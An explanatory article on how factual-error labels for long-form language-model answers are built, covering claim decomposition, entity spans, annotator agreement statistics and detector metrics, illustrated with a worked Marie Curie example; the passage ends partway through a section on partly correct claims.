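# How factual-error labels are produced for long-form generation benchmarks, and how they affect the evaluation of error detectors

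## What a factual-error label is and what it is used for

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write answers several paragraphs long, and some of the statements in them are false. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations. A factual-error label records whether one piece of such an answer is true or false. A benchmark (a standard test set) for long answers consists largely of these labels, attached to answers that one or more models wrote to a fixed list of questions.

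The labeler may be a person, a language model or a pipeline that combines the two. Before labeling an answer, it has to choose how to divide the answer into parts and where to look for evidence. Both choices affect which errors end up in the benchmark.

### Why a long answer has no single verdict

Take a short invented answer to a question about Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with her husband Pierre, and the prize in Chemistry in 1910.

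The answer's only error is the date of Marie Curie's Chemistry prize, which she won in 1911. If a grader has to mark the whole answer right or wrong, passing it hides the error, while failing it gives it the same mark as an answer that gets her birthplace, her birth year and both prizes wrong. In *FActScore*, an early method for scoring AI-written biographies, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave this mixture of true and false statements as a reason to abandon the single right-or-wrong judgment.

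Length makes the difficulty worse. The biographies that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues contained about 35 separate facts each. If a model gets 98% of its facts right and its mistakes are independent, about half of its 35-fact answers will still contain at least one mistake. The figure is 97% for a model that gets 90% right and nearly 100% for one that gets 80% right. Whole-answer marks would barely separate the last two models, although one makes mistakes twice as often as the other.

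### From an answer to a set of labels

Most labeling methods follow roughly the same steps, starting with collecting answers. Researchers write or borrow a list of prompts, run one or more models on them and usually discard the answers in which the model declined to respond. The choice of prompts affects how many errors the answers contain. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked models to give as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible because they wanted answers with many errors. The share of false statements in a benchmark built this way may differ from the share an ordinary user would see.

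Next comes the choice of unit. A labeler can give verdicts on sentences, on names and dates, or on claims, which are statements that can be true or false. An atomic claim states a single piece of information. Splitting an answer into claims for separate checking is decomposition, and it normally goes together with decontextualisation, which means rewriting each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. The words "the prize in Chemistry in 1910" are useless to a fact-checker who has not seen the rest of the sentence. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" is something one can look up. The Curie answer yields eight atomic claims, though another labeler might reasonably merge some of them:

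| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie. | Supported |
| Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Supported |
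| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. | Contradicted |

The labeler then drops any claim it cannot check or does not need to check. If the answer had ended with "Her courage still inspires young scientists", the labeler would have dropped that sentence because an encyclopedia could not confirm or refute it. Min and colleagues also had their annotators set aside facts irrelevant to the prompt.

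The labeler looks for evidence about each remaining claim, typically in Wikipedia or through a web search, and compares the claim with that evidence. The verdict may be supported, contradicted or insufficient evidence, although many methods use only supported and not supported. If two labelers reach different verdicts on the same claim, a further review, called adjudication, can decide between them.

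The last step is to combine the verdicts. The evidence supports seven of the eight Curie claims, so the answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is 87.5%. The same error gives an error rate of 12.5% if we count the eight claims, 50% if we count the two sentences, and 100% if we count the answer as a whole.

A known weakness of factual precision is that a model can raise it by writing less. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026), which presents a method for correcting long answers, therefore also reports F1@K. This is the harmonic mean of factual precision and the fraction of a target of K supported claims that the answer reaches (capped at 1). With a target of ten, the Curie answer reaches 0.7 of the target and scores 0.78. A one-line answer stating only her birthplace would have perfect factual precision but an F1@10 of 0.18.

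Labeling by hand is slow. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human labels, which helps explain why language models now do much of the work.

### What the labels are for

The oldest use of factual-error labels is to measure how often a model errs. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart released with GPT-5, shows that the older model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and gpt-5-thinking 4.5%, a nearly threefold improvement. The same chart shows that 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's had at least one major incorrect claim, an improvement of more than four and a half times. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a reader who sees only one will get a different idea of the progress.

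Researchers also use labels to train detectors, which are systems that predict which parts of an answer are wrong, often without looking anything up. A detector that runs while a model is in use is called a monitor. Obeso and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on labels that another language model produced using web search. A probe trained this way learns to reproduce the labeler's judgments, so systematic errors in those judgments push the probe toward the same errors.

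The remaining use is scoring detectors. Researchers hold back some labeled answers, run the detector on them and compare its output with the labels. Labels used this way are called reference labels, whether or not they are correct. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) want reference labels to be verified but accept realistic mistakes in training labels, since developers rarely have clean ones. The stricter standard for reference labels makes sense because a wrong one changes a detector's score without any change in the detector, whereas a wrong training label may make the detector itself worse.

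### Factuality and faithfulness

An answer can be wrong because it disagrees with the world or with a supplied source text, such as an article that a model has to summarize. Agreement with the world is called factuality and agreement with the source is called faithfulness, and an answer can have either without the other.

Suppose a model writes about Curie from a leaflet that misprints the date of her Chemistry prize as 1910. An answer that repeats the misprint is faithful to the leaflet but factually false. If instead the leaflet covers only her Physics prize, the model might add from memory that she won the Chemistry prize in 1911. This is true, but the leaflet doesn't support it, so a strict faithfulness check counts it as an error.

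Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally define a faithfulness criterion and a factual criterion for answers that come with a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer contains a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual criterion, at least one claim must contradict the reference, or be specific and untrue. The two criteria agree on a correct bare answer, on a wrong answer and on a correct answer with a false detail added. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference omits.

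Faithfulness to the source is the right standard for a summary, but an answer that a model writes from memory has no source text, so it should be judged by whether it is true. A labeler can still slip unnoticed from judging truth to judging faithfulness, for instance by marking a claim false because the single page it consulted does not mention the claim. The terminology does little to prevent this mistake. Chen and colleagues, for example, call hallucinations "intrinsic" if they conflict with the source and "extrinsic" if they cannot be verified from the source.

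### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each claim a score, with higher scores for claims more likely to be wrong. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every claim above it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 claims with entirely correct labels, and a detector flags 17 of them:

| | Wrong claims | Right claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
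| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of claims that are truly wrong, here 10%. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the detector flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the detector flags, 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, 8 out of 17, or 47%. (This precision describes the detector and is unrelated to the factual precision of an answer.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.59.

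More than half of the flags in this example are false alarms, even though the false positive rate is only 10%, because right claims outnumber wrong ones nine to one. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. With the same 80% recall and 10% false positive rate, precision rises to 89% when half of the claims are wrong and falls to about 7% when only one in a hundred is wrong. F1 rises and falls with precision, so F1 scores from benchmarks with different prevalence are of little use for judging which detector is better.

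AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a chosen threshold or on prevalence. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim scores above a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. The Curie answer has one wrong claim and seven right ones, which makes seven pairs. If the 1910 claim scores above six of the right claims and below the seventh, the AUC is 6/7, or 0.86. A benchmark pools the claims from many answers and counts all the pairs in the same way. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On answers from the model Llama-3.3-70B, the best detector that Obeso and colleagues trained reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that relies on the model's uncertainty.

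AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. A hospital monitoring medical answers, for example, might tolerate false alarms on at most 10% of correct claims. The useful measure is then recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is the share of wrong claims the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag exactly 10% of correct claims. In the 100-claim example, this recall is 80%. Two detectors with the same AUC can have considerably different recall at this false positive rate.

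### Measuring agreement between labelers

These measures all depend on the reference labels being correct. Checking the labels is harder, because there is usually no list of true answers to compare them with. Researchers commonly have two people label the same claims independently and measure how often they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since two annotators who both misremember the date of the Chemistry prize can agree on the wrong label.

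Percentage agreement is the share of claims on which both annotators give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and chance-corrected measures try to remove it. Cohen's kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned verdicts at random, at their usual rates. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha pools all annotators' verdicts to estimate chance disagreement, and it also works with more than two annotators and with missing verdicts. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

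When errors are rare, the corrected figures can look alarming beside the raw one. Here two annotators have each labeled the same 100 claims:

| | Annotator B: wrong | Annotator B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: wrong | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Annotator A: right | 7 | 84 | 91 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Annotators A and B agree on 85 of 100 claims. A answers "right" 91% of the time and B 92% of the time, so they would agree on about 84% of claims even if they answered at random at those rates. Kappa is (0.850 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or 0.04. Alpha uses all 200 verdicts, of which 17 are "wrong" and 183 are "right", and the 15 claims on which the annotators disagree. With two annotators and two possible verdicts, Krippendorff's formula reduces to 1 − (199 × 15) / (17 × 183), which is also 0.04.

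If the annotators have the same 15 disagreements but agree that 42 claims are wrong and 43 are right, agreement is still 85%, but both kappa and alpha rise to 0.70. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through similar cases, including one with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05. When annotators flag very few claims, a few marks can determine the coefficient. If each annotator flags one claim out of 100, and they flag different ones, they agree on 98% of the claims, but alpha is slightly below zero. *Exposía* (2026), on the assessment of academic writing, describes the same effect for penalty marks that graders seldom give.

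The low figure in the table above reflects real disagreement rather than a quirk of the formula. Of the 16 claims that at least one annotator marked wrong, both marked only one wrong. The annotators agree well about which claims are correct but hardly at all about which are errors, and a detector has to find the errors.

Computing agreement separately for each verdict shows this. For "wrong", agreement is twice the number of claims that both call wrong, divided by the total number of "wrong" verdicts the two gave, which comes to 2/17, or 12%. For "right" it is 168/183, or 92%. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 88% of left eyes, with a kappa of 0.18. Computed separately,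 their agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

A kappa or alpha should therefore be reported with the prevalence of errors. Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between two annotators of short answers, in a dataset where 38% to 51% of each model's answers were wrong. Kowalska and colleagues found kappa fairly stable when prevalence is between 25% and 75%, so the 0.81 is easy to interpret. Annotators who made mistakes at the same rate would find it much harder to reach that kappa on long answers in which one claim in twenty is false.

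## Choosing the unit: sentences, atomic claims and entities

Prevalence affects a detector's precision, its F1 and the kappa between annotators, and the labeler partly decides it by choosing what to count. The Curie answer has one error, the date 1910. Each row of this table divides the same two sentences in a defensible way:

| Unit | Number of units | Wrong units | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
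| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentences | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Claims that keep date, place and partner together | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Atomic claims, without the two that a dated claim already implies | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Atomic claims, with the marriage merged into the shared prize | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| All the atomic claims listed earlier | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Names, prizes and dates | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

A detector with the 80% recall and 10% false positive rate from the earlier example would have 89% precision on these sentences but 53% on the full list of atomic claims. A real detector's recall and false positive rate would also change with the unit, so scores from a sentence benchmark and a claim benchmark can differ for several reasons.

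Researchers have not agreed on a rule for when to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. The natural split is one claim per state, but a labeler could also extract "California exists". Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely, both between two people and between people and language models, especially over how finely to split conditions and sentences joined by "and". They attribute this to a conflict between keeping claims short and making each one stand on its own, since short claims usually depend on others.

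Annotators agree more when they edit the same draft. For *VISTA*, a method for checking chatbot conversations, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) gave three linguistics students a machine-made list of claims for each chatbot turn and let them add, edit or delete items. The overlap between two students' lists averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical lists, probably in part because they started from the same draft.

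### FActScore and the atomic claim

Most current methods derive from FActScore. Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from obscure to famous, and had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (which searches the web) write a biography of each. InstructGPT then split every sentence into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected its lists. The annotators split its claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so InstructGPT tended to split sentences more finely than they wanted.

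A second group of annotators, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test, compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. Two people labeled each claim in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's.

Each biography's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. The formula relies on the assumptions that nobody could reasonably dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim, that Wikipedia does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

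The treatment of irrelevant claims can change a model's score substantially. Min and colleagues report that 50.0% of ChatGPT's results were supported, 27.5% were not supported, 8.3% were irrelevant and 14.2% were refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, so it excludes refusals but counts irrelevant claims against the model, even if they are true. Without irrelevant claims, ChatGPT would score about 65%, and PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant search results, would rise from 71.5% to about 85%.

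The main argument for labeling atomic claims is that sentences are often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Annotators who label whole sentences must either mark such a sentence wrong or use a "partly supported" category, which different annotators may interpret differently.

### What later methods extract

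Biographies suit FActScore because almost every sentence in them states a checkable fact. Other long answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) cites an answer that likens a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. If a labeler extracts that figure of speech as a claim, no evidence will support it and the model's score will fall.

VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. Each one describes a single event or state, with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. The extracting model's input includes up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore extracts about two claims per sentence from biographies and almost none from short stories.

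Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, a method that checks claims through web search and uses FActScore's splitting prompt. The raters preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of 360 comparisons. But they had been told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so the comparison is a weak test of whether a list is complete.

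Metropolitansky and Larson tested the completeness of extracted claims by breaking each sentence into small pieces of information, classifying each piece as verifiable or not, and checking which pieces the claims covered. They also introduced an extraction method called Claimify. A language model first removes unverifiable content from a sentence. It then looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" with two possible referents, and discards the whole sentence if the context does not settle the meaning. Finally, it writes claims from what remains.

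The comparison below uses answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o running all four methods. DnD splits and decontextualises text in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims that follow from the source text | Verifiable information covered | Unverifiable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
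| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful to the answer, but they leave out 44% of the verifiable material. SAFE and DnD cover far more but also include most of the unverifiable material. Claimify has the best balance, although its own designers ran the comparison, used one dataset, and had a language model do most of the grading. They reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the model's coverage labels.

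Later work tries to make claim extraction more complete, faster and better suited to the system that checks the claims. *VeriFact* (2025) targets incomplete and missing claims, and extracts an average of 32.3 claims per answer, compared with 15.8 for the earlier method VERIFY. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses one small model trained to extract and check all the claims in a single pass, because the usual pipeline can take 100 seconds per answer.

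Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, used reinforcement learning to train a decomposer. It received one reward when a separate model, the verifier, reached the right verdict on its claims, and another when the claims met a quality checklist. This kind of training fits the claims to one verifier's strengths, so they may suit another verifier less well.

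### How splitting creates wrong labels

In the simplest failure, the decomposer changes a fact while splitting an answer into claims. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a biography that gives a false birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the decomposer writes the true date into the claim, the verifier correctly finds the claim supported, and the benchmark labels the answer's false date as correct. The benchmark then counts a false alarm against a detector that correctly flags the date. Language models may be especially prone to this error when they have learned the correct fact. For example, a model splitting the Curie answer could easily change the year to 1911.

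Splitting a sentence into claims can also produce nonsense. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested PredPatt, a grammar-based tool, on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees. One resulting claim was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

Lost context is harder to notice because the claim may look fine. FActScore's prompt extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Flaherty, but nobody can check that claim without knowing who "his" refers to. Splitting an answer into sentences before extracting claims makes losing context more likely. Lewis and colleagues found that FActScore's accuracy on one set of conversations was 11.4% lower with DeepSeek-V3 and 4.4% lower with GPT-4o when they used its original sentence splitting than when they gave each model the whole turn.

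An omitted claim gets no label, so if it is false, a detector that flags it gets no credit and may be penalized if the benchmark treats unlabeled text as correct. The omitted claims are often ones that an answer takes for granted. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" contains a claim about embroidery as well as one about the speaker, and a decomposer has to write out both. Incomplete claims can also affect labels. When people repaired faulty claims by hand in the *VeriFact* study, 24.9% of the repaired claims switched between correct and incorrect.

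Trivial and repeated claims may distort the totals even when all their labels are correct. The raters in the VeriScore study complained that SAFE had split a remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". FActScore's human-labeled data contains similar cases. One sentence says that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in three television shows, and Wikipedia confirms only one. The claim list still has four supported claims and two unsupported ones, because it includes statements such as "ASAP is a TV show". Annotators marked two further claims irrelevant.

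Padding of this sort also inflates a detector's AUC. In the earlier Curie example, the 1910 claim scored above six of the seven right claims, for an AUC of 0.86. If "Warsaw is a place", "1867 is a year" and "Physics is a science" are added, and the detector gives all three low scores, as any reasonable detector would, the AUC rises to 9/10, or 0.90, although the detector is no better at finding errors. Repetition can instead raise the error rate. If "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1910" and "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910" were added to the original eight claims, three of the ten would be wrong because of a single date.

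Splitting a sentence into claims can remove a false relation between two true facts. Take the invented sentence "Marie Curie moved to Paris because she had won the Nobel Prize in Physics". Both events happened, but she moved more than a decade before she won. A decomposer that returns "Marie Curie moved to Paris" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" produces two supported claims and no error. Song and colleagues similarly note that a sentence about the precedent set by Andrew Johnson's impeachment loses its meaning when it is split. The decomposer that Magomere and colleagues trained must list relations such as cause, time, comparison and negation before it writes any claims.

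### Decontextualisation and the risk of adding information

Decontextualisation is meant to preserve context, but it is hard to tell from a claim alone whether it contains enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark it false. Conversely, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete, although only one court fits that description.

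The Claimify paper judges decontextualisation by its effect on the verdict. A language model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence for each version separately and compares the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's, 12.5% of SAFE's and 13.0% of DnD's. Some of these changes may come from the separate searches rather than the added context, so the figures are best read as rough upper estimates of how many labels are wrong because the claim lacked context.

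In another 8% to 10% of cases both versions were supported, but the evidence for the shorter claim did not support the fuller one. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about Stephen Miller's part in designing immigration policy. A search could confirm the claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings, in which case the label would be correct only by luck.

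Adding context can also produce wrong labels. The added words are themselves claims, and a verifier may reject the whole statement because of them. Suppose a decomposer rewrites the first Curie claim as "Marie Curie, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, was born in Warsaw". The wrong year makes the statement false, so the correct birthplace is labelled "contradicted". A detector that rightly doesn't flag the birthplace is then scored as missing an error.

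The decomposer may also add facts that the answer never stated. *Molecular Facts*, a 2024 method by Gunjal and Durrett, adds identifying details when a name could belong to several people. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the language model draws these details from its own memory, which may be wrong, rather than from the surrounding text. Such additions may partly explain DnD's low faithfulness score in the table above, but DnD also splits the text in the same step, so the cause is uncertain.

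Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reviewer can see what came from the answer and what the decomposer added. It discards sentences it cannot interpret, which avoids guessing but causes some omissions.

### The same answers, split differently

The cleanest way to measure how much these choices matter is to keep the answers fixed and change only the decomposer. Wanner and colleagues did this with FActScore's biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 language models. The table gives averages over the 12 models for four of the decomposers they tried. Their own prompt used examples based on Bertrand Russell's theory that complex statements are built from minimal facts. WiCE is a dataset of Wikipedia claims that came with a prompt for splitting them.

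| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Claims supported by the original sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-inspired prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The Russell-inspired prompt yields more than twice as many claims as WiCE's, but the average score is the same. PredPatt yields about as many claims as FActScore's prompt but scores 11 points lower. In this experiment, unfaithful claims affected scores far more than fine splitting did. They also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 came first with every prompted decomposer but third with PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This check is easy to run and would catch many facts changed during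 decomposition, but it cannot recover omitted ones.

The average score can stay stable even when individual verdicts are wrong. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared verdicts with human labels using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts (guessing gives 50%). On single claims from Wikipedia, splitting with FActScore's prompt raised the balanced accuracy of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, VeriScore's prompt raised balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 67.3%, while FActScore's lowered it to 57.9%.

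Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off:

gain from splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

Here A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original text and k_d is that of the smaller claims. The term e_r is the chance that a single search misleads the verifier, and E is the combined chance of error from splitting the text and from the many searches that follow. With invented values of 5% for e_r and 15% for E, a weak verifier that improves from 60% to 80% on simpler claims gains 11 percentage points overall, while a strong one that improves only from 85% to 90% loses about 4. Hu and colleagues did not measure E and e_r separately, so the formula offers a way to interpret the results but does not prove the explanation.

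In their most direct test, they asked GPT-4o to split texts into an exact number of claims. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, which contain more to split, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Poor claims also account for much of the lost accuracy. When GPT-4o reviewed and repaired the output of FActScore's prompt, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers recovered from 57.9% to 67.0%.

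Other experiments also found that splitting claims does not always help. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller verifiers, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More*, a 2025 paper on checking numerical claims, found that splitting them into sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues. However, *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a risk of checking a three-part claim whole, which is that a verifier may miss a contradiction in one part when strong evidence supports the other two.

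Whether splitting a claim helps verification often seems to depend on whether each smaller claim gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with matching evidence. Reusing the original claim's evidence brought almost no gain on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another.

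Claim size also has to suit the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that a verifier's confidence closely tracks its accuracy across claim sizes, and used that confidence to train a system when to stop splitting. Magomere and colleagues measured that system at 1.7 claims per text, against 22.9 for FActScore's prompt and 8.1 for their own decomposer, which scored about six points of F1 above both. When the same 8-billion-parameter model did the splitting, VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims per text and scored four points above FActScore's. Intermediate claim counts did best, at least with the one verifier they used for these three decomposers.

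All these accuracies, from Hu and colleagues onward, are for the combined verdict on a whole text. One mistaken claim can flip that verdict, so the accuracies do not show what share of claim labels are wrong. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, gives more direct evidence from a manual review of 120 randomly chosen passages and their claims. Eleven passages had problems, and in five of these the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the claims changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Splitting may therefore be a minor source of error with a careful decomposer in a narrow field, but there is less reason to be confident about the older prompts that many existing benchmarks use.

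### Entity spans

Labelers can avoid rewriting by marking words in the answer. An entity span is a stretch of text that names something specific, such as a person, place, organisation, date or number. The Curie answer has eight: Marie Curie, Warsaw, 1867, the Nobel Prize in Physics, 1903, Pierre, the prize in Chemistry, and 1910. A labeler marks 1910 as wrong and the others as right.

Span labels are convenient for detectors that work while a model is writing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a probe can score each one. A span label marks exactly which tokens are wrong, which is why Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on entities.

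Claims are harder to map to tokens. The claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" contains her name, but the original sentence uses "She". The word "Chemistry" belongs both to this contradicted claim and to the supported claim that she won the Chemistry prize, so it is unclear which label the token should get. Wanner and colleagues mention a dataset, PropSegmEnt, that marks which words of the original sentence belong to each claim, but a word can still belong to both a true claim and a false one.

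However, entity spans have a serious limitation: they miss errors in how entities are related. In "Marie Curie was Pierre Curie's sister", both names refer to real people and the error is in the word "sister". In "Marie Curie refused the Nobel Prize in Physics", the error is in the verb. Entity spans would also miss the false reason for her move to Paris, since Paris and the prize are both real and both belong in her biography. If a benchmark labels only entities, a detector's score doesn't depend on whether it catches such errors.

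Even when an error involves entities, the labeler may have to choose which one to mark as wrong. "Pierre Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" becomes true if one changes Pierre to Marie, or Chemistry to Physics. Two careful annotators could mark different words, and a detector that agreed with one would be wrong according to the other. The guidelines need a rule for this, such as always marking the later entity.

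Entity-level labels also need a definition of a wrong entity. Min and colleagues mention an earlier shortcut that checked whether the names in a text appear in an article about its topic. A sentence misdating Curie's Chemistry prize to 1903 would pass, because her article contains that year. The labeler has to judge whether the entity is correct in its place in the sentence, which still requires working out the claim around it.

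### Matching the unit to the detector

Entity spans are the natural choice for a monitor that must react before the model finishes its answer, provided that most of the errors that matter are wrong names, dates and numbers. They may not suit a medical monitor, because "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" contain the same entities, so labels on entities alone could miss the error.

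Atomic claims suit a detector that reads the finished answer and passes suspect statements to a fact-checker or a correction system. They can express a false relation if the decomposer keeps the relation intact, and each claim specifies what the next system should look up. However, they are subject to all the splitting errors above. Sentence labels avoid most of those errors and work well for a tool that shows an editor where to look. They are too coarse for a tool that must identify what is wrong, because many sentences mix true and false claims.

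Whole-answer labels fit a system that decides only whether to show or withhold an answer. Even then, it may be safer to derive them from claim labels than to ask annotators for one overall judgment. When Lewis and colleagues relabeled chatbot turns claim by claim, they disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of turns, mostly because they found unverifiable content in turns originally marked as fine. About a third of these newly flagged turns contained only subjective or uncertain statements, while the other 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims. Lewis and colleagues caution that different instructions may explain some of the disagreement.

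A benchmark can support several units if it records which words of the answer each claim came from. Its users can then combine claim labels into sentence or answer labels, and trace a wrong claim back to the text. They can't recover claim labels from sentence labels, because marking the second Curie sentence as wrong doesn't show that the error is in the year.

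## Claims that are partly correct, and how verdicts are combined

An atomic claim can be partly right and partly wrong. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" has the right person and prize but the wrong year, and it can't be split further because "in 1910" is not a claim on its own. Labelers call such a claim partly correct, but they also use that label for statements with no false words. This causes problems when researchers use the labels to score a detector of false statements.

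### Four meanings of "partly correct"

The Curie answer and some variations on it illustrate the four cases:

| Case | Example | Is it true? | What the reader gets wrong or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong detail | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. | No | The year was 1911 |
| Imprecise value | She won her second prize about ten years after her first. | Depends on the tolerance | The gap was eight years |
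| Misleading omission | She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with her husband Pierre. | Yes | The couple were not the only winners |
| Incomplete answer | "The Nobel Prize in Physics", in reply to "Which Nobel Prizes did she win?" | Yes | The Chemistry prize |

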